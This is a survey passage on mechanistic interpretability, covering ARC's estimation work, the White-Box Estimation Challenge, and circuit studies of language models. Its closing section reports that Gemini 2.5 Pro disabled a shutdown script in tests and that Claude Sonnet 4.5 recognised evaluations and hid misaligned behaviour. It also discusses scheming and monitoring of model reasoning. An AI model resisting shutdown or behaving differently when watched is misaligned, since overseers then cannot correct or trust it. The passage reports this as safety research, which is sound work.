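ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimization, since it probably had to make the coefficients in the middle wedges nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood. The 40-bit count is better supported than the figure it is compared with, which ARC argues for but does not measure.

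This analysis checks the wedges one by one, which is practical for six, but the number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a much deeper network, checking them all would take more computation than sampling and would add more bits of surprise than the weights contain.

ARC next analysed a network with four neurons and 32 weights, which takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Even for a network this small, ARC considered a region-by-region explanation inadequate. It instead used approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduce both computation and surprise by letting one calculation stand in for several similar ones. It produced two estimates, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match sampling, and ARC believes that it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this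 than it was for the smaller one. ARC also learned from the analysis how to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

### A network with 432 weights

The largest network that ARC has studied in depth has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. There are too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features instead, and it found clear roles for five of the neurons. After rescaling, their weights are close to whole numbers. When a number x arrives, they compute approximately

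new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

The next table follows these formulas for a list that begins 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.4.

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

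The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is 0.5 after the first number and 1.2 from then on.

Neuron 7 holds the gap between the maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 each hold a similar gap, but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. After the fourth number, neuron 1 therefore leaves out the 1.2 and holds 0.1, the gap between the largest remaining number, 0.5, and the latest number, 0.4.

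These leave-one-out maximums are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten maximums with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate.

ARC does not count this as an explanation, though many researchers would be pleased with it, because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections and no clear role yet. The hand-built network shows one way to do the task, but it has six more neurons than the trained one, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to parts of the hand-built network. The formulas are approximate, and their errors matter more for the neurons that combine several others. Someone who knew only these features could not deduce that the network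 is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 90%.

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. They can test a method with little compute by adding noise to the weights, which changes the network's accuracy, and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy versions.

One reader who took up the challenge found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the 16 activations together move along a spiral as the network processes the list, and their position on the spiral indicates when a large number appeared. A shift about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The second reader also found that the network was 100% accurate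 when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers.

These accounts cover neurons that ARC had left unexplained, but they rely partly on patterns observed in sample runs. Estimating the accuracy would require deducing the same patterns from the weights. The second reader came closer by working out which neurons are active at each step. Once the active neurons are fixed, the network is linear, and its remaining steps combine into a single matrix. Neither reader estimated the accuracy, and nobody appears to have met the challenge since.

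### The matching sampling principle

ARC expects such challenges to be solvable because of a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling if given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and people need not be able to read it.

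Suppose that sampling would use N runs of the network. The estimator may use about as much computation as those N runs, and its squared error must be no larger than

variance of the network's output ÷ N,

which is the expected squared error of sampling. There is a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the right answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into two parts. The estimator has to give the average output for a randomly chosen first part, so a single stored number is not enough.

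The argument for the principle is that a large deviation from the expected average must have a cause. ARC's example is a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several parts of the circuit share inputs, an explanation can include this fact and the estimator can correct for it. If only ten of the bits affect the output, the explanation can identify them, and the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

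This argument makes the principle plausible but does not prove it, and without a definition of "mechanistic" nobody can state it precisely enough to prove. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the principle would even imply that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

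The explanation also has to be found. ARC therefore proposes a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm observes training and builds the explanation alongside the network, in about the time that training takes. The estimator can use this explanation without checking it, whereas the verifier in a compact proof has to give a valid result even when the explanation is false. ARC accepts an unchecked explanation because it only requires accuracy on average over the randomness in training.

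### Wide random networks

ARC began with untrained networks. Wu and colleagues studied networks with random weights and ordinary layers of equal width. The task is to find a network's average output over random inputs from a normal distribution, given its weights.

Cumulant propagation computes statistics of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This calculation is exact in the first layer. Later layers receive inputs that have passed through ReLU and no longer follow a bell curve, so the method also has to describe how their distribution differs from a bell curve.

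Cumulants provide this description. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones the variances and covariances, which show how pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from one. The method calculates all cumulants up to a chosen order and ignores most of the rest, in effect assuming that neurons have no more complicated relations. This works well in wide layers, where each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated terms.

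Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough accuracy target, the method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, but their experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four.

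The advantage shrinks with depth because each layer's approximation is the starting point for the next. In networks with eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width, which would mean that widening the network restores the advantage. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth increases without limit.

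The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, the researchers estimated how likely an output neuron's weighted sum was to exceed a high threshold. Sampling with the same amount of computation would allow 5,695 runs, which would usually miss any event much rarer than 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimates had a relative error below 30% for events about 100 times rarer, at roughly 1 in 570,000. This matters to ARC because its long-term aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, which may be too rare to show up in tests.

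A network with random weights has not learned anything, so it contains no algorithm. These results address the other half of the problem, the leftover noise that took most of the work in compact proofs. ARC hopes to extend the method to trained networks by treating their weights as a structured part plus a random part, and by updating the estimate at each step of training. So far it has reported only partial progress, on networks with a very wide hidden layer where training changes just the second layer of weights.

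### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the AI competition platform AIcrowd announced a public contest to improve these methods. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. The score, where lower is better, is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, down to a minimum share. ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

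In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, far deeper than those on which cumulant propagation had done well. For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to give cumulant methods a better chance.

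The table compares scores from the two phases, taken from the public leaderboards and contestants' own reports, not from the final evaluation. Covariance propagation is the simple version of ARC's method that stops at second-order cumulants.

| Method | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Covariance propagation | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Improved sampling with a correction from the weights (Team Puffi) | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | – |
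| No sampling (Team Puffi in phase 1, 504aldo in phase 2) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Leading public entry (August and September) | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | About 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

In phase 1, much of the improvement over plain sampling came from choosing better inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of inputs spread very evenly over a sphere. The set is the same for every network, whatever its weights, yet the entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Another write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, reports that improved sampling beat covariance propagation.

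jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the methods that contestants had published. Four of them had independently built the same set of 66,048 points. One proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of that many points could reduce the error by more than about 0.02%, as long as no point counts negatively. Further progress would have to come from cheaper calculations, from negative weights, or from a method that adapts to each network.

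Some sampling entries adapted to the network, for example by skipping neurons that were never active on a trial set of inputs, which saved computation. Team Puffi also calculated statistics from the weights for about the first third of the layers and used them to correct the sampled result, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%. Spreading the sample points evenly helped more, since plain random points had more than twice the error in the team's tests. The team's sampling-free entry was more accurate than ARC's third-order method on the same networks but scored about 18 times worse than the team's sampling entry.

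The published methods may not represent the best-scoring entries. An earlier version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites a contestant who found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all without a description. In a final rescoring, AIcrowd removed the two highest entries, whose scores no published technique could explain. The new first-place entry scored about 35 times better than plain sampling, and its method is also unpublished. jamesrahenry guesses from its accuracy and compute use that it weights the sample points differently for each network.

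Phase 2 produced much stronger evidence for working from the weights. In September 2026, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth, published a complete sampling-free method in *Everything we tried*. It started from ARC's third-order method, which would have used 3.7 times the allowed computation. Third-order cumulants for 1,024 neurons form a table of about a billion numbers, so 504aldo stored them in compressed form and simplified the older contributions. The resulting method scored about 200 times better than plain sampling.

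The method approximates part of the fourth-order cumulants by multiplying the covariances by one number per layer. The contestant fitted these numbers to eight sample networks instead of deducing them from the weights. The approximation halved the squared error, but the contestant does not know why it works. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote all the code, and the contestant chose what to try and ran the experiments.

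The leading entries in September scored about twice as well as this one. The leading contestants had not explained their methods, and 504aldo could not work out how they achieved such accuracy with so little compute. Their entries probably relied heavily on the weights too, since the sampling improvements that contestants described in phase 1 gained a factor of about seven at most, while the leaders beat plain sampling by a factor of more than 400.

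AIcrowd closed submissions on 17 October 2026, and contestants expected the winners to be announced on 15 November, but no final ranking appears to be public yet. The ranking will depend on each team's results on new networks, so methods tuned too closely to the public networks may drop.

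## How much of a language model's computation has been recovered

The trained networks that researchers have come closest to fully understanding each do one task and have between ten and about 227,000 weights. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million weights and can continue any text. To recover one of its algorithms, researchers first have to separate that algorithm from everything else the same weights do.

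### Why the step from toy networks is hard

A language model seems to use far more features than it has neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that it stores them by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Suppose two neurons have to hold three features, and the model uses the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, a later layer that reads along the three directions gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the two false readings into zero. If the first two features occur together, the layer gets only 0.5 for each. This works well as long as features rarely occur together, but the first neuron now responds to all three, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone which one is present.

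*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger network in which everything has its own place and few things connect.

Circuits overlap too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation of what a weight does for one kind of text may be wrong for another. Language models also contain backup components that take over when a researcher removes the ones that normally do a job. Researchers found these backups in the first detailed study of a language model's circuit for a natural task.

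### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A simple way to find the right name would be to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

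"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from GPT-2 small's output to find the attention heads that help it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It replaced each head's output with the output from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes to the logits. It then looked for earlier heads that influenced the ones whose replacement had changed the prediction. This search identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, which the paper grouped into seven classes.

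| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | The second "John" | Pass on the same position by a different route |
| S-inhibition | The last word | Use that position to turn the name movers away from "John" |
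| Name mover | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | The last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

With all other heads held at their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead for the right name. The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the lead fell by only 5%. They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so favors having substitutes. Deleting a line of quicksort usually breaks it, which shows that the line was needed, but removing a component of GPT-2 can have little effect even when that component normally does most of a job.

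Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have the same effect. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets that produced the largest differences, they found some where the circuit's lead and the model's lead differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit is therefore missing part of how the model handles names.

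The researchers also left out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the neurons. Removing any single layer other than the first did little damage, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The researchers also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a failure. Since the model finds the right name by detecting the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. When the sentence "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

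### Two accounts of arithmetic

Arithmetic is a better test of whether researchers can recover an algorithm, because every problem has one right answer and the textbook method, column addition, is familiar. Nobody has yet reported a general language model that adds this way in a single pass.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, solve problems such as 226 − 68, covering all four basic operations. They patched in activations from other problems and found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they held everything outside this circuit at its average, the right answer kept about 96% of its normal score. But the circuit includes most of the feed-forward layers in their entirety, so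 this result shows where the arithmetic happens but not how the layers do it.

To find out how the model does arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most influential neurons in each of the 16 later layers. Many follow rules that a person can recognise. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Each rule slightly raises the right answer's score, and these increases add up. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

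The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a rule from their list, counting a match when the problems that activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covers. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. This is good evidence that the neurons carry out the rules they were matched to. It is weaker evidence that the list is the right one, because the researchers wrote the rules after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human preferences may have shaped the categories.

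Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, and at Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that the models use a version of the clock from the modular addition network. Each number from 0 to 99 has a position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line that grows with the number. They call the combined shape a helix. Adding 36 and 59 then means adding angles:

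| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is at or near 95 |

The large circle separates 94 and 95 by only 3.6 degrees, but the small circles separate them clearly. All four circles put 50 and 150 in the same place, so the straight line is needed to distinguish sums above 99 from those 100 lower.

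The main evidence comes from patching, in which the researchers ran a problem with the wrong first number, then overwrote the activations for that number. Putting in the true activations raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. Putting in a helix, which describes each number with nine values, raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with about as many terms raised it by up to 3.09. The helix was a less complete description on other tasks. It did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

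In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the test problems, and replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserves about 75% of that performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 do the addition itself, which turns the two helices into one, though they suspect the layers use trigonometric identities.

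### Tracing features through a replacement model

Both groups worked with the model's own neurons. A different approach is to read features from a replacement model. The simplest kind is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations h at one layer as a combination of a few features from a very long list:

feature activations = φ(A·h + a)

reconstruction = B·(feature activations) + b ≈ h

Here φ is a function such as ReLU, and training sets the tables A and B and the constants a and b to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping few features active. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. A language model then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

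Circuit tracing starts by replacing the feed-forward layers with transcoders. For one prompt, researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest contributions in a diagram called an attribution graph. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2025 to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. The other has features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described carrying the 1 instead.

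The graph accounts for one prompt, so someone who wants the model's general procedure for addition has to piece it together from many graphs. The Anthropic group found its graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Gao and colleagues also note that the graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the connections between features are too noisy to read without choosing a prompt first.

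The three accounts of arithmetic conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that takes its input from the ten-number circle for the sum, and activates above some threshold, will be active for sums with certain last digits. One that takes its input from the hundred-number circle will be active for a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues would call both neurons heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call them parts of the clock. The split in Claude between the sum's last digit and its rough size also fits one small circle and one large one.

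They do disagree about the step that nobody has isolated. If the layers multiply cosines and sines, one formula covers all pairs of numbers, and the model has an algorithm in the usual sense. If the layers instead store separate rules for different combinations, as the feature for 6 and 9 suggests, the model has something closer to a table of last digits. Models may also use different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for the clock in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and they acknowledge that it may be one of several methods.

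Neither account yet explains failure as well as the analysis of quicksort does. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of these additions right, which we would not expect if it used column addition or an exact clock. Nikankin and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in Llama 3 8B and found that the heuristic neurons gave the correct number slightly less support when the model was wrong. The wrong answers had more relevant heuristics on average, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the errors.

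### Features that change with the wording

An interpretation of a replacement model applies to the original model only to the extent that the two match. OpenAI replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), the modified model performed no better than GPT-4 had after 10% of its training.

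Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features stay the same when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. In their example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for biological cultures. After a slight rewording, the strongest features are about workplace culture, so a safety reviewer who relied on them would let the request through.

The overlap compares the 20 most active features before a paraphrase with the 20 most active after it. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, and the table gives its average over all layers. An overlap of 0.79 means that about 18 of the 20 features stayed in the top 20, and 0.13 means that about five did.

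| Model | Replacement | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Rephrased by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
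| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% when one word is swapped for a synonym and 95% for a full rephrasing, but these figures come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder. The drops were smaller for the other replacements, though a full rephrasing still changed many of the top features in all of them.

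Some of the change may be real, since GPT-2 itself predicts a different next word after 21% of the single-word substitutions. High overlap can also mislead, because a replacement layer that always activated the same harmless features would score a perfect 1. Stable features therefore mean little unless the replacement layer also closely approximates the original, which is why Ladner and Althoff certified limits on its error. For the autoencoder in one of GPT-2's earliest layers, the error in any activation is at most about 1, but substituting synonyms changes the model's own activations by similar amounts.

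Training the autoencoder against the verifier tightened these limits and cut the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive every synonym substitution. More fundamentally, Ladner and Althoff cite findings that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that labels for features from a model with random weights score about as well as labels for features from a trained one.

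### Training models with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided replacement models by training language models that are easier to interpret. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few input and output connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a feature over many neurons.

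They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right continuation a probability of about 86%, with all other neurons and channels held at their averages. One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

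1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises that of the single mark.

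The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its neurons and attention channels have 41 connections in total, so most of the connections serve other purposes, but a person can check all 41 one by one.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head responds when the average is above a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give 0.01. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the model did fail on long lists. It also failed when they put stray opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on the long lists too. For this one task, researchers could answer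 all five questions that computer scientists can answer about quicksort, including where the procedure fails.

At equal overall performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model ruined its performance on the task, which shows that the model needs them. Keeping only the circuit shows less, because it means replacing the other nodes' activity with averages, which can preserve useful information. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing. A less clean circuit, which tracks a variable's type through a program, used two attention heads with 100 connections, and the researchers could describe its algorithm only in outline.

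Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same capability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it worse at predicting code, while making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both its performance and its readability. Keeping the circuits readable has proved difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build leading models this way.

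Researchers have tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model alongside linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other type of mark. The effect was weaker for a second feature.

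Work on sparse models has since moved from circuits to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models such as Pythia.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition also looks for readable parts in the weights, but in a model that someone has trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the company Goodfire, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

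W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far its input points in the direction V and writes that amount in the direction U. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows, which leaves room for features in superposition. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and the model needs as few of them as possible on any input. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each input.

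Bushnaq and colleagues count parts of the model as not needed only if the output stays the same when any combination of them is left on, fully or partly, and they search for the combinations that change the output most. Other methods usually remove all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once. The stricter test stops the method from producing narrow pieces that look right only when everything else is off. When the method had room for eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were given.

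The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token. One example shows how much the stricter test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the pieces responsible for this prediction, first without the search for damaging combinations and then with it.

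| What runs | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 0.586 |
| Only the 6 pieces from the first search | 0.895 |
| Those 6, plus the most damaging mix of the others | Below 0.0005 |
| Only the 150 pieces from the second search | 1.000 |
| Those 150, plus the most damaging mix of the others | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb by favouring a pronoun. The six do better than the whole model, but this is not strong confirmation of that account, because they leave out whatever normally holds back competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, because most of it tests a circuit with everything else switched off or held fixed.

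How many steps the search should take is a matter of judgement. The test in the table used four. On ordinary text, the decomposition stays fairly close to the original model when the search takes 20 steps but breaks down completely at 160. The researchers argue that a correct decomposition need not withstand every possible combination. This is reasonable, but it means that the number of pieces in an explanation depends partly on the strength of the test.

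When all its pieces are active, the decomposed model performs as well as the original did after 82% of its training. When only the pieces that each input is supposed to need are active, it performs as well as the original did after 8% to 12%. Identifying the pieces also doesn't explain what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues explain two pathways in the 150-piece graph and do not attempt the rest. Their graph for closing an angle bracket after "< u , v" has 158 pieces, most of which seem to specialise in closing delimiters.

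Researchers could already use some of what they had learned to edit the model. They changed the output direction of one piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", so that the model completes emoticons with a surprised face. Editing the token ":" itself would have affected every colon, including those outside emoticons.

### Circuits explained by AI agents

Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they interpreted by hand. At that rate, people could never interpret a whole language model, so several groups have given the work to AI agents.

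*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits. The transformers were compiled from RASP programs and then retrained so that their weights look more natural. An agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It examines one component at a time, proposes what the component does, writes code to test the idea with interventions, and tries again if the test fails.

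The best agent at identifying roles chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of the components. Always choosing the most common role would score 44%, because 72 of the 163 components have it. The best agent at describing the whole task was right for 83% of the circuits. When the agents had to describe in words what a component does, the best score was 0.59 out of 1. Their first guesses were usually sensible. They more often went wrong when they planned the test, ran the code, or stopped before they had settled the question.

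Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components of a circuit for adding three numbers that other researchers had found in Llama 3 8B. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Stronger models have been released since.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows why known answers are important here. It compared the findings of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 with six published circuit analyses, including the one for indirect objects. The agent ran about 14 experiments per component and often agreed with the human experts, but a version that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about as well. The model appeared to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and could guess others from superficial clues.

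The published answers were sometimes wrong too. Researchers had described one head in Pythia 160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time.

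## Whether large models can be understood to quicksort's standard

Researchers have explained individual circuits in small language models, but they disagree about whether anyone could explain a large model completely and whether it is worth trying. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering. That same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

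### What full understanding would be good for

Gao compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger. Programmers who add print statements learn a little from each run and may piece the results together into a misleading picture. With a debugger, they can inspect the running program directly, and they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, for example when nobody can tell from outside whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate).

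The DeepMind team thinks partial understanding is often enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

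Their other main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become good at recognising tests. The researchers compared the activations for a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted it while the model ran. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test to do this. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

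The Gemini result depended on the model writing down its reasoning, which newer models need to do less often. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes examining activations more important, but the Sonnet example shows that researchers can do so without fully understanding the model.

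A commenter under Gao's essay argues that there is a limit to what partial methods can achieve. If developers train or select models using a warning signal from the activations, they favour models that have the problem but don't trigger the signal. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the problem at its source. The commenter concedes that reaching this understanding may take ten years and a lot of AI labour.

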